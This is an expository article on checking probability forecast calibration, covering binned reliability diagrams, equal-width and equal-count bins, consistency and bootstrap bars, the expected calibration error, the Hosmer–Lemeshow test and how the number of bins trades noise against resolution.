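# Checking the calibration of probability forecasts: binned reliability diagrams and cumulative plots

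## What calibration means when almost every forecast is a different number

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events then happen. If a weather service is calibrated, it rains on about 60% of the days it gives a 60% chance of rain. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) traces this comparison to meteorologists of the early 1900s, who suggested stating forecasts as probabilities and checking them against observed frequencies. Medicine, statistics, social science and computer science have since taken it up, under names such as reliability, realism and validity. Machine learning has revived interest in calibration because modern classifiers attach a probability to every answer, people use those probabilities in medical diagnosis and other serious decisions, and researchers have often found them poorly calibrated even when the answers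 are accurate.

A classifier may give one case a probability of 0.7312 and the next 0.7318, and never give either number again. With only one case at 0.7312, we can't check whether the event happens in 73.12% of such cases. A reliability diagram instead groups cases with similar forecasts and compares each group's average forecast with its average outcome. A cumulative plot sorts the cases by forecast and shows the running total of the forecast errors.

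The *score* S is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a predictor assigns to a yes-or-no event. The *outcome* R is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. The *calibration function* r(s) = P(R = 1 | S = s) is the true frequency of the event among cases with score s. Perfect calibration means r(s) = s at every score the predictor uses. *Miscalibration* is the difference r(s) − s, at one score or on average over a range of scores. If events with a score of 0.7 happen 60% of the time, the miscalibration at 0.7 is −0.1.

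*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an equivalent definition of perfect calibration. Each real outcome is replaced with the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the score. The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when this replacement leaves the joint distribution of scores and outcomes unchanged. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's record therefore has as much random scatter as a record of these coin tosses.

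The calibration function also depends on the population. Suppose a predictor is calibrated on one set of cases and then tested on another with twice as many positive cases and the same negatives. The odds of the event double at every score, so cases with a score of 0.5 now turn out positive two times in three, and cases with a score of 0.8 eight times in nine. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that a predictor can stay calibrated when the share of positives shifts like this only if its scores are all 0 or 1 and always right.

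### One forecast, issued a hundred times

Calibration is easiest to check when a forecaster repeats the same number. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (Tygert, 2020) and *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) both start from 100 independent events, each with a forecast of 80%. If the forecasts are right, the expected number that occur is 80. The actual number will vary around 80, so the check is whether it differs from 80 by more than chance would explain.

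An outcome that is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise has mean s. It lies 1 − s above the mean with probability s, and s below it with probability 1 − s. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s), or 0.16 at s = 0.8. Variances of independent outcomes add, so the count over 100 such outcomes has variance 16 and standard deviation 4.

Seventy-five hits is then 1.25 standard deviations below expectation. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a count at least five above or below 80 about one time in four, so 75 hits is no evidence of a fault. It is not much evidence of good calibration either, since a forecaster whose "80%" events happen 75% of the time would get 75 hits more often than any other number. More data would make it easier to tell these two forecasters apart. With 10,000 forecasts, the standard deviation of the count is 40,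 so 7,500 hits would be 12.5 standard deviations below the expected 8,000.

Outcomes are noisiest in the middle of the scale, because s(1 − s) peaks at 0.25 when s = 0.5 and falls to 0.0475 at s = 0.05 and s = 0.95.

The same count works when a forecaster uses only a few values. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) evaluates rain forecasts saved at 11 levels, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The 80% check can be repeated at each level, with a separate count and standard deviation. For rain of at least 0.25 mm, twelve hours ahead, the event happened about 90% of the time when a trained network gave it a 90% probability, and about 77% of the time when the control forecasts did.

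### When no score occurs twice

Most statistical and machine-learning methods can output any number between 0 and 1, and Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, note that the forecast values are then typically all different. For a single case with a score of 0.73, the outcome is 1 or 0, so the gap between outcome and score is either +0.27 or −0.73. Even under perfect calibration, the average size of this gap is about 0.39, which is larger than almost any miscalibration an analyst would hope to find. One outcome therefore gives almost no information about r(0.73), and collecting more data brings new scores instead of a second 0.73. Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, makes the general point that calibration is a claim about a whole function, while the probability that a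 forecast takes any one exact value is typically zero.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, use the term global balance for when the mean score equals the mean outcome. Every calibrated predictor meets this condition, but a badly miscalibrated one can meet it too. For example, a predictor could give half its cases 0.2 and half 0.8, with the events happening 80% of the time after a 0.2 and 20% of the time after a 0.8. Both averages would be 0.5. Bröcker regards forecasts that meet only this condition as generally inadequate for decisions.

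We therefore have to estimate r(0.73) from cases with nearby scores, such as 0.71, 0.72 or 0.75, and assume that the calibration function changes little between them. Every method pools nearby cases in some form, but the methods differ in how they do it. A reliability diagram groups the scores into bins and treats all cases in a bin alike. Kernel smoothing gives closer cases more weight. Isotonic regression merges neighbouring cases wherever the estimated curve would otherwise fall as the score rises. With a cumulative plot, the reader does the pooling by choosing the stretch of the graph over which to judge the slope.

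Pooling forecasts can hide miscalibration because errors of opposite sign cancel. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) uses "quasi-bucket" for a group whose members do not share one true probability. The average outcome in such a group estimates the average of the true probabilities. Suppose half the group has a score of 0.70 and a true frequency of 0.75, and the other half has a score of 0.76 and a true frequency of 0.71. The average score and the average frequency are then both 0.73, so the group appears perfectly calibrated.

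Lee and colleagues prove that no method can do without the assumption about neighbouring forecasts. They consider calibration functions that are continuous but can vary arbitrarily fast around the diagonal r(s) = s. For any test with a 5% false alarm rate, and any number of observations, some function in this class has a calibration error of at least 0.1 but goes undetected about 95% of the time or more. For that function, the test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting calibration at random one time in twenty. The theorem concerns the worst function at each sample size, so enough data might still expose a particular fault. But when a test finds no miscalibration, trusting the result always requires some assumption about smoothness. Lee and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for many neural networks, though hard to verify, and expect it to fail for predictors with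 obvious jumps, such as decision trees trained on discrete features.

### Calibration is not the ability to tell cases apart

A calibrated predictor can still be useless. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, a population is split equally between two types of case. The event happens in 90% of the first type and 10% of the second. A predictor that gives every case a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens in half of all cases, but it can't rank one case above another. A predictor that gives the first type 0.9 and the second type 0.1 is equally well calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, is 0.25 for the constant predictor and 0.09 for the informed one, where lower is better.

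*Discrimination*, or resolution, is the ability to separate cases that end in the event from cases that do not. A forecaster who always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is calibrated but has no discrimination. The reverse is also possible. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judge whether a cell is a blast, an immature blood cell, and half the cells are blasts. Someone who is completely confident and wrong about every cell has the worst possible calibration but the highest possible resolution, because reversing their answers would classify every cell correctly.

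Real forecasts show the same split in milder form. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare methods of forecasting rain at Niamey, in Niger, over 92 days in the summer of 2016. A statistically corrected weather model and a purely data-driven method had almost the same miscalibration, 0.018 and 0.017 on the scale of the Brier score. The data-driven method had higher discrimination, 0.056 compared with 0.030, which accounts for nearly all of its better Brier score. In Italian football, *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) finds that a structural model and the betting market were about equally well calibrated, but the market was decisively sharper. A base-rate forecast on the same matches was almost perfectly calibrated but carried almost no information about who would win.

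So good calibration on a plot doesn't mean that a forecaster is good overall. Recalibrating the forecasts also doesn't help to tell cases apart. An analyst who relabels every 0.8 as 0.7 can make the forecast match how often the events happen, but two cases that had the same score will still have the same score.

### The null hypothesis, and when independence fails

To judge whether a deviation is larger than chance would produce, Tygert and Arrieta-Ibarra et al. both use the usual null hypothesis that the outcomes are independent and each equals 1 with probability equal to its own score. The total number of events then has a mean equal to the sum of the scores and a variance equal to the sum of s(1 − s) over all the cases, where s is a case's score. The 80% example is the special case in which all the scores are equal.

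The hypothesis includes both calibration and independence, and outcomes can be dependent even when calibration is perfect. For example, a storm system that lasts three days makes three neighbouring days wet together. Suppose the 100 forecasts of 80% came in 20 clusters of five, with all five outcomes in a cluster always the same. The expected count would still be 80, but the standard deviation would rise from 4 to about 9. Seventy hits would be 2.5 standard deviations below the expected count under independence, which would suggest miscalibration, but only 1.1 below it with these clusters, which is an ordinary result. With positive dependence of this kind, a calibrated forecaster fails the test too often.

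Large data sets are especially prone to dependence between forecasts. Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, evaluate 929 forecasts from roughly 60 calendar days, so on average about 15 forecasts share each day's weather. *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System* (2026) reports a test set of 3.11 million grid points drawn from only 33 cases. Its researchers allowed for some of the dependence when they computed confidence intervals. They sorted the forecast start times into four blocks, with four hours between the times in a block, and drew each random resample from a single block. A formula that treated the 3.11 million points as independent would give error bars much too narrow.

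Bröcker works out a case in which dependence over time causes fewer problems. Suppose a forecaster issues a forecast each day for the next day only, and each score s is the correct probability given everything known so far, including all earlier outcomes. Yesterday's error is then known when the new forecast is issued, and the new error averages zero whatever yesterday's was. The errors are therefore uncorrelated even though storms cluster, and the variance of the summed errors is still, on average, the sum of s(1 − s). The argument fails for a five-day forecast issued daily, because the outcomes of several earlier forecasts are still unknown when the next one is issued, and one unexpected storm can affect the errors of them all. It also does not cover forecasts made for many places at the same time.

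### Ten forecasts for the arithmetic

A small invented data set is enough to show how to compute each method's results. It has ten different forecasts, evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95.

| Forecast | Score | Outcome | Outcome minus score | Variance s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1 | +0.85 | 0.1275 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1 | +0.65 | 0.2275 |
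| 5 | 0.45 | 1 | +0.55 | 0.2475 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.55 | 0.2475 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1 | +0.35 | 0.2275 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 1 | +0.15 | 0.1275 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | +0.05 | 0.0475 |

The ten scores add up to 5 and six events occurred, so the average score is 0.5 and the average outcome is 0.6. Under the null hypothesis, the number of events has a variance of 1.675, the sum of the last column, and a standard deviation of about 1.29. Six events is 0.77 standard deviations above the expected number, and any count from three to seven would be within 1.6 standard deviations of it. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, since ten forecasts are far too few to show whether a predictor is calibrated or to justify interpreting any apparent pattern.

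## How a binned reliability diagram is built and read

A reliability diagram applies the check on 100 forecasts of 80% to one group of similar scores after another, and shows all the results on one graph. The construction, as Tygert describes it, takes four steps:

1. Sort the forecasts by score, keeping each outcome with its score.
2. Divide the sorted list into m groups of neighbours, called bins.
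3. In each bin j, average the n_j scores to get S̄_j and the n_j outcomes to get R̄_j.
4. Plot one point per bin, with S̄_j on the horizontal axis and R̄_j on the vertical axis, and add the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

Outcomes are 0 or 1, so R̄_j is the share of the bin's cases in which the event happened. Many diagrams show this share as a bar. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, prefers points joined by a line because they are easier to inspect. The line only helps readers follow the points, since there are no data between them.

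The diagram handles yes-or-no events, so analysts must first turn a classifier's choice among many answers into a yes-or-no event. Most define the event as "the classifier's top answer is right" and use the probability of that answer as the score. Analysts can also check each possible answer separately, which Lane calls more restrictive because overestimates for one answer can't cancel underestimates for another.

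### Above and below the diagonal

A point above the diagonal means events in that bin happened more often than the scores implied, so the scores were too low. A point below it means the scores were too high. The vertical distance from the diagonal estimates the average miscalibration in the bin.

A curve below the diagonal shows that the forecast probabilities are too high. This is often called "overconfidence", which fits when the score is the probability that an answer is right but can mislead for events such as rain. If a forecaster says 20% when it rains 10% of the time, the point is below the diagonal, but the accurate forecast of 10% would have expressed more confidence that it would stay dry. A forecaster whose probabilities are too extreme in both directions has points above the diagonal at low scores and below it at high scores.

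### Why the point belongs at the average score

Some diagrams place each point at the midpoint of its bin. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, an online tool from the US weather agency, groups forecasts into 10% intervals and labels them by their midpoints, from 5% and 15% up to 95%. Using the midpoint is harmless only if the scores in the bin average to it, because for a calibrated forecaster the expected average outcome in a bin equals the average score, wherever in the bin the scores lie.

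Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View...*, give an example with a bin from 0 to 0.1, where the average score is 0.02 and the average outcome is 0.08. The gap is 0.06, but it would look half as large if measured from the bin's midpoint, 0.05. A calibrated predictor whose scores in this bin averaged 0.08 would produce a bar of the same height, and measured from the midpoint it would appear to be off by 0.03. More data would not remove this kind of error, because it comes from using the midpoint, not from noise.

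### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, while equal-count bins hold equal numbers of forecasts. The two methods give the same bins if the scores are evenly spaced, but real scores often cluster near one end, especially when the event is rare.

Tygert's simulations include scores that grow with the square of their rank, so they cluster near 0. With 1,000 such scores between 0 and 1, the lowest of ten equal-width bins would hold 316 forecasts and the highest would hold 51. For a calibrated forecaster, the standard deviation of the average outcome would be about 0.01 in the lowest bin, 0.06 in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.03 in the highest. A gap between the average forecast and the average outcome that is strong evidence of miscalibration in the lowest bin could therefore be ordinary noise in the bin from 0.4 to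 0.5.

Ten equal-count bins would hold 100 forecasts each. The lowest would cover scores from 0 to 0.01 and the highest from 0.81 to 1. This gives fine detail where the data are plentiful but lumps together very different forecasts at the top. Equal counts make the error bars roughly equal, as Tygert expects, only when the scores are not extreme, because the noise also depends on s(1 − s). With 100 forecasts, the standard deviation is 0.05 near a score of 0.5 and about 0.006 in the lowest bin. In Tygert's test with 100 skewed scores, the equal-count diagram gave the more reliable estimates.

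Repeated scores cause a further problem for equal-count bins. A boundary can fall within a run of identical scores, and the analyst must decide which bin to put them in. Dimitriadis and colleagues identify this as the typical reason diagrams with equal-count bins remain unstable.

### A compromise for thunderstorm forecasts

Pathak and colleagues combine the two kinds of bin to evaluate StormScope, a machine-learning system that forecasts storms up to three hours ahead. Each of the 16 runs in the forecast ensemble predicts a strong radar echo in some fraction of the 33-kilometre square around a grid point, and the score is the average of these fractions. The outcome is the fraction of the same square where the radar then showed a strong echo. Outcomes can take any value from 0 to 1, but they are averaged within each bin as before.

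Each forecast first goes into the nearest of 101 fine bins, centred on 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. For each bin, the researchers keep the number of forecasts, the sum of the scores and the sum of the outcomes. From these totals they can compute exact averages for any merged bin without returning to the individual grid points.

They then merge the fine bins into a small number of bins with roughly equal counts, subject to a minimum count and a maximum span of 0.1. Nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, so without the cap on span, the few high ones would end up in one misleadingly broad bin. In the example with 1,000 skewed scores, the same cap would split the top five of the ten equal-count bins. Each point goes at the average score of its bin, because the midpoint can be far from that average when the bin widths differ.

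The curves for StormScope and the operational weather model it is compared with lie below the diagonal, so both systems overestimate the probability of strong echoes. StormScope's curves are closer to the diagonal. For the strongest echoes, the curves stop at probabilities below 0.4 because most of the runs rarely agree on such an intense storm. The diagram therefore doesn't show how reliable either system's higher probabilities would be for these echoes.

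### Showing the noise

Even a calibrated forecaster's points miss the diagonal by chance, so the diagram needs to show how large a miss is ordinary. The simplest way is to give the number of forecasts in each bin, usually in a small histogram below the diagram. Readers can then discount a point far from the diagonal if its bin holds only six forecasts, but they have to judge the size of the noise themselves.

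Lane's example diagram adds a standard error to each point. The usual formula is the square root of R̄_j(1 − R̄_j)/n_j, where R̄_j is the fraction of events in bin j that happened and n_j is the number of forecasts in the bin. The formula fails in small bins where every outcome is the same. For example, if a bin holds two forecasts and both events happened, it gives an error of zero.

Tygert uses the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the old. The method draws n pairs at random, with replacement, from the n observed pairs of score and outcome, so some pairs can appear more than once and others not at all. It plots the reliability diagram of the new sample as a thin grey line and repeats the process 20 times. The estimate of the calibration function is more uncertain where the grey lines spread out. Tygert equates the 20 lines with roughly 95% confidence, but the range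 they cover at any single bin is closer to 90%, because a 21st line drawn the same way would fall outside it about two times in 21.

Bröcker and Smith (2007) introduced consistency bars in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*. The bars show where the points would probably fall if the forecasts were calibrated. The method resamples the scores, gives each an artificial outcome that is 1 with probability equal to the score, and averages the outcomes in each bin. It repeats this many times, and a 95% consistency bar covers the middle 95% of a bin's simulated averages. The bars lie around the diagonal, and a real point outside its bar is evidence of miscalibration.

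Bootstrap lines and confidence bars lie around the observed points instead, and show which true frequencies are compatible with the data. In the example of 75 hits from 100 forecasts of 80%, the 95% consistency bar runs from about 0.72 to 0.88 and contains the observed 0.75. A 95% confidence bar runs from about 0.67 to 0.83 and contains the forecast value of 0.80. Both bars therefore indicate that the deviation could be due to chance. Consistency bars check this more directly, while confidence bars are more useful for estimating how large the miscalibration might be.

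Even for a calibrated forecaster, each point falls outside its 95% bar about one time in twenty. As Tygert warns, a diagram with 100 bins will therefore have around five such points. With ten independent bins, the chance that at least one point falls outside its bar is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Widening each bar to 99.5% lowers this chance to about 5%. A run of neighbouring points on the same side of the diagonal is more convincing evidence of miscalibration than one stray point.

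These bars assume that the cases are independent. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, show that correlation over time can push perfectly reliable forecasts further from the diagonal. They study forecasts of whole distributions, such as the range of possible wind speeds, and build wider bars by simulating series with similar correlation. They consider independence more acceptable for yes-or-no events, because the cases in any one bin may be scattered thinly over the period. This reasoning is weak for thunderstorm forecasts on a grid, because one storm can put thousands of neighbouring cases in the same bin.

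### The binned calibration error

Researchers often reduce the diagram to a single number, the expected or estimated calibration error (ECE). It is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the observations:

ECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) · |R̄_j − S̄_j|

An ECE of 0.05 means that the average outcome and the average score in a bin differ by five percentage points on average, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts. Taking absolute differences stops errors in different bins from cancelling, but it also means the ECE can't show whether the scores were too high or too low. Errors of opposite sign within one bin still cancel.

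Kängsepp and colleagues prove that the ECE is also the average vertical distance, over all the forecasts, between the diagonal and a curve fitted to the outcomes by least squares. The curve must rise at 45 degrees within each bin but may jump between bins. The calculation therefore treats miscalibration as constant across a bin, whereas a flat-topped bar suggests that the event's frequency is constant. They propose drawing the bars with sloping tops, so that each top stays the same distance above or below the diagonal across its bin, with that distance equal to the estimated error.

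Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use the same name for an average that weights each bin by its width, measured from the lowest score in the bin to the lowest score in the next. This average estimates the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal, while the usual weighting by number of observations estimates the average error per forecast. The two can differ greatly when scores are skewed. If 90% of forecasts lie between 0 and 0.1 with a gap of 0.01, and the other 10% lie between 0.1 and 1 with a gap of 0.2, weighting by observations gives 0.029 and weighting by width gives about 0.18. Published values are comparable only if they were computed with the same bins and weights.

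### The ten forecasts in two, five and ten bins

The scores in the ten-forecast example are evenly spaced, so equal-width and equal-count bins coincide.

| Number of bins | Scores in the bin | Average score | Average outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.6 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 | +0.40 |
| 5 | 0.25, 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
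| 5 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.0 | +0.10 |

With two bins, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.25. With five, it is (0.40 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.10)/5 = 0.18. With ten, each forecast has its own bin, so the ECE is the average absolute difference between outcome and score, 4.2/10 = 0.42. The ECE changes for the same ten forecasts because the number of bins affects how much of the noise cancels within them. With five bins, for example, the forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 share a bin. The event happened at 0.45 and not at 0.55, so the gaps of +0.55 and −0.55 cancel.

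The two-bin diagram is a flat line at 0.6, as if the scores carried no information, while the five-bin diagram is flat at 0.5 and then jumps to 1.

Consistency bars show that this is only weak evidence of miscalibration. If the five lowest scores were calibrated, the chance of three or more events among them would be about 9%. With the scores held fixed, the 95% bar for the lower bin runs from 0 to 0.6, so the observed frequency of 0.6 is at its upper end. The bar for the upper bin runs from 0.4 to 1, and the observed frequency, also 0.6, is well within it.

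### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test combines the gaps in all the bins into one significance test. It is a favourite for checking prediction models in medicine and epidemiology, according to Henzi, Puke and Dimitriadis (2023), in *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*. For each bin, let O_j be the number of events that happened and E_j the number expected, which is the sum of the scores. The statistic adds up the squared differences for events and for non-events:

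C = Σ_j [ (O_j − E_j)² / E_j + (O_j − E_j)² / (n_j − E_j) ]

The two terms combine into n_j(R̄_j − S̄_j)² / [S̄_j(1 − S̄_j)]. A gap of a given size therefore contributes more when the bin holds more forecasts, or when the average score is close to 0 or 1, where outcomes vary less.

If the forecasts are calibrated and the sample is large, C approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. With g bins, it has g degrees of freedom, or g − 2 if the same data were used to fit the model. The p-value is the probability that a calibrated forecaster would get a C at least as large as the one observed. The test usually uses ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts.

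For the ten forecasts, two bins give C = 3.87 and a p-value of about 0.14, while five bins give C = 4.54 and a p-value of about 0.47. The lowest of the five bins contributes 3.56 of the 4.54, because it had one event when the expected number was only 0.2. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable with such small expected counts, so these figures only illustrate the calculation.

With enough data and bins fixed in advance, the test rejects calibrated forecasts at roughly the intended rate. In simulations by Henzi and colleagues with 1,024 to 8,192 calibrated forecasts and ten equal-count bins, it rejected calibration 4.5% to 6.2% of the time at the 5% level. But the result on a particular data set can depend heavily on which bins the analyst chose.

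They show this with predictions of credit card default in Taiwan in 2005. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and recalibrated its predictions on separate data. They then tested both sets of predictions on another 6,000 customers, using 5 to 20 bins and five ways of setting the bin boundaries, for 80 versions of the test. All 80 rejected the hypothesis that the original predictions were calibrated, with p-values near zero. For the recalibrated predictions, the p-values ranged from almost 0 to 0.91. With equal-width bins, going from 11 bins to 12 lowered the p-value from 0.77 to 0.02.

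The full range somewhat overstates the problem an analyst would normally face. Of the 80 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, and 16 of those came from a single rule, which sorted customers with identical scores by outcome, defaulters first, before cutting the list into bins. Using the outcomes to form the bins invalidates the test. The handling of ties mattered because recalibration had produced many identical scores. With the two equal-count rules that kept tied customers together, the test never rejected calibration at any number of bins. With equal-width bins, which also keep tied customers together, it rejected calibration in five of 16 versions. An analyst who tried several reasonable binnings could therefore have reported either result.

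## How the number of bins trades noise against resolution

Using more bins narrows the range of scores in each bin, so the diagram can show variation in miscalibration that wider bins would average out. It also leaves fewer outcomes in each bin, which makes the averages noisier.

### The noise in one bin

Suppose n forecasts fall evenly into m bins, so that each bin holds n/m of them. Near a score of 0.5, each outcome has a variance of 0.25. The average of n/m independent outcomes then has a variance of 0.25 m/n and a standard error of

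0.5 · √(m/n)

With 1,000 forecasts, the standard error is 0.05 for ten bins and 0.16 for 100. If events with scores near 0.5 happen 65% of the time, the gap of 0.15 is three standard errors with ten bins but less than one with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as much data or a quarter as many bins.

### Cancellation inside a bin

The *true calibration error* is the average of |r(S) − S| over all the scores a predictor issues. It is a population quantity, so it has no sampling noise. With unlimited data, the gap in a bin would equal the average of r(s) − s over the scores in it. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, so the size of the gap is at most the average of |r(s) − s| in the bin. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) sums this inequality over the bins to prove that, in the population, the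 ECE is at most the true calibration error for any fixed set of bins.

In an example from the same work, a predictor issues scores of 1/4 and 3/4 equally often, but the event happens half the time after either score. The true calibration error is 1/4. A single bin from 0 to 1 gives an ECE of 0, because the errors of +1/4 and −1/4 cancel, while two bins with a boundary at 1/2 give the correct value. Splitting an existing bin can never lower the population ECE, but switching to more bins with different boundaries can lower it, because a new bin may straddle a point where the miscalibration changes sign.

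Binning lowers the average absolute error (ECE) only when the error changes sign within a bin. *V-ECE* (2026) therefore treats estimating the ECE as a classification problem, in which each score is classified by whether the true frequency is above or below it. If a forecaster's probabilities are too low below 0.5 and too high above it, using two bins that meet at 0.5 does not lower the ECE. Two bins still make a poor diagram, because they show only two averages and not how the miscalibration varies within each bin.

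### Why the best number of bins grows as the cube root of n

Suppose a forecaster's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are too extreme, with r(s) = 0.25 + 0.5s. The miscalibration, r(s) − s, is then 0.25 − 0.5s, which falls linearly from 0.25 at s = 0 to −0.25 at s = 1. A diagram with m equal bins estimates this line with one constant per bin. The mean squared error of this estimate has two parts.

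Across a bin of width 1/m, the miscalibration changes by 0.5/m. Values spread evenly over a range of length w have a mean squared distance of w²/12 from their average, so the squared bias is (0.5/m)²/12, or about 0.0208/m². The variance of an outcome, r(1 − r), averages 0.229 over the scores, and averaging n/m outcomes divides it by n/m. The sum is

mean squared error = 0.0208/m² + 0.229 · m/n

For 1,000 forecasts this gives:

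| Number of bins | Squared bias | Variance | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0005 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 0.0011 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.0006 | 0.0014 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0023 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0046 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.000002 | 0.0229 | 0.151 |

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the minimum at m³ = 0.18n, or m ≈ 0.57 times the cube root of n. The best number is about six bins for 1,000 forecasts and 57 for a million. Doubling the number of bins is worthwhile only with eight times the data. The minimum is fairly flat. With 1,000 forecasts, using ten bins instead of six raises the typical error from 0.044 to 0.050.

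The same calculation works for other smooth calibration functions. If the slope of the miscalibration is bounded, the squared bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/m² and the variance grows as m/n, so balancing them gives a number of bins proportional to n^(1/3). The typical error then falls as 1/n^(1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times more data. If the miscalibration were twice as steep and the noise the same, the best number of bins would be about 1.6 times larger.

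Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the average distance between the measured ECE and the true calibration error, assuming that the calibration function has a slope of at most L. For m equal-width bins and n forecasts, the bound is (1 + L)/m from binning plus √(2m log 2 / n) from sampling. The number of bins that minimizes this bound grows as the cube root of n. They derive the same growth rate for equal-count bins.

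This rule describes how the number of bins should grow, but it doesn't give a reliable number for a single data set. With L = 0.5 and n = 1,000, as in the example above, Futami and Fujisawa's bound is smallest at about 19 bins, three times the number that best estimates the curve. Even with 19 bins, the bound guarantees only that the average error is below about 0.24. It is much looser than a calculation for one known line because it must hold for every calibration function with that slope.

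For a calibration function with a well-behaved second derivative, the general theory of curve estimation allows an error that falls as 1/n^(2/5). Futami and Fujisawa conclude that this extra smoothness does not improve the rate for binning, because replacing each score with its bin's average introduces an error of order 1/m however smooth the function is.

### Why a calibrated predictor has a positive ECE

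The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so a calibrated forecaster's chance misses add up instead of cancelling. For n calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and grouped into m bins, the expected ECE is roughly 0.31 · √(m/n). With 1,000 forecasts, that is about 0.03 for ten bins and 0.10 for 100. A reader who took the 0.10 at face value would think the probabilities were wrong by ten percentage points on average.

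The bias is easier to calculate for squared gaps. If a bin's true average miscalibration is d, then

expected (R̄_j − S̄_j)² = d² + variance of R̄_j

where the scores are held fixed. The noise adds its whole variance to the squared miscalibration. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) finds the same upward bias in estimates that smooth the outcomes with a kernel, so bins are not the only cause. Its description of binning as a primitive low-pass filter fits the trade-off well: averaging removes rapid noise along with rapid changes in the calibration function.

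In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the scores and accuracy of real image classifiers, then generated new data from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error exactly. In one experiment, they drew a million samples of 200 forecasts from a perfectly calibrated model, and the ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large. The bias grew as the true error approached zero. The number of bins that minimized the bias increased with the sample size.

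Noise raises the measured ECE, while cancellation within bins lowers it. Futami and Fujisawa prove that the measured ECE is, on average, at least as large as the population ECE for the same bins. The population ECE, in turn, is at most the true calibration error. A measured ECE is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error.

### The noise floor

Collecting more data does not remove this bias if the analyst uses all of it to make narrower bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove this for the squared ECE, which averages the squared gaps over the bins, weighted by their width. Let ν(s) be the number of outcomes in the bin that contains the score s. For a calibrated predictor, the expected squared gap in that bin is about s(1 − s)/ν(s), which is the variance of the average outcome. As the bins narrow, the weighted sum approaches an integral:

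expected squared ECE → ∫ s(1 − s)/ν(s) ds, from s = 0 to s = 1

With 16 outcomes in every bin, ν(s) is 16. The integral of s(1 − s) from 0 to 1 is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so the expected squared ECE is near (1/6)/16 = 0.0104. This value doesn't depend on the sample size, so a calibrated predictor has about the same expected squared ECE with 1,600 forecasts in 100 bins as with 16 million forecasts in a million bins. Its square root is about 0.10, and the ordinary ECE would be about 0.08. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call this limit a noise floor.

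One set of simulations keeps 16 outcomes in every bin as the sample grows and averages the results over nine calibrated data sets and nine miscalibrated ones. The two groups have similar ECEs, which stay about the same however large the samples become.

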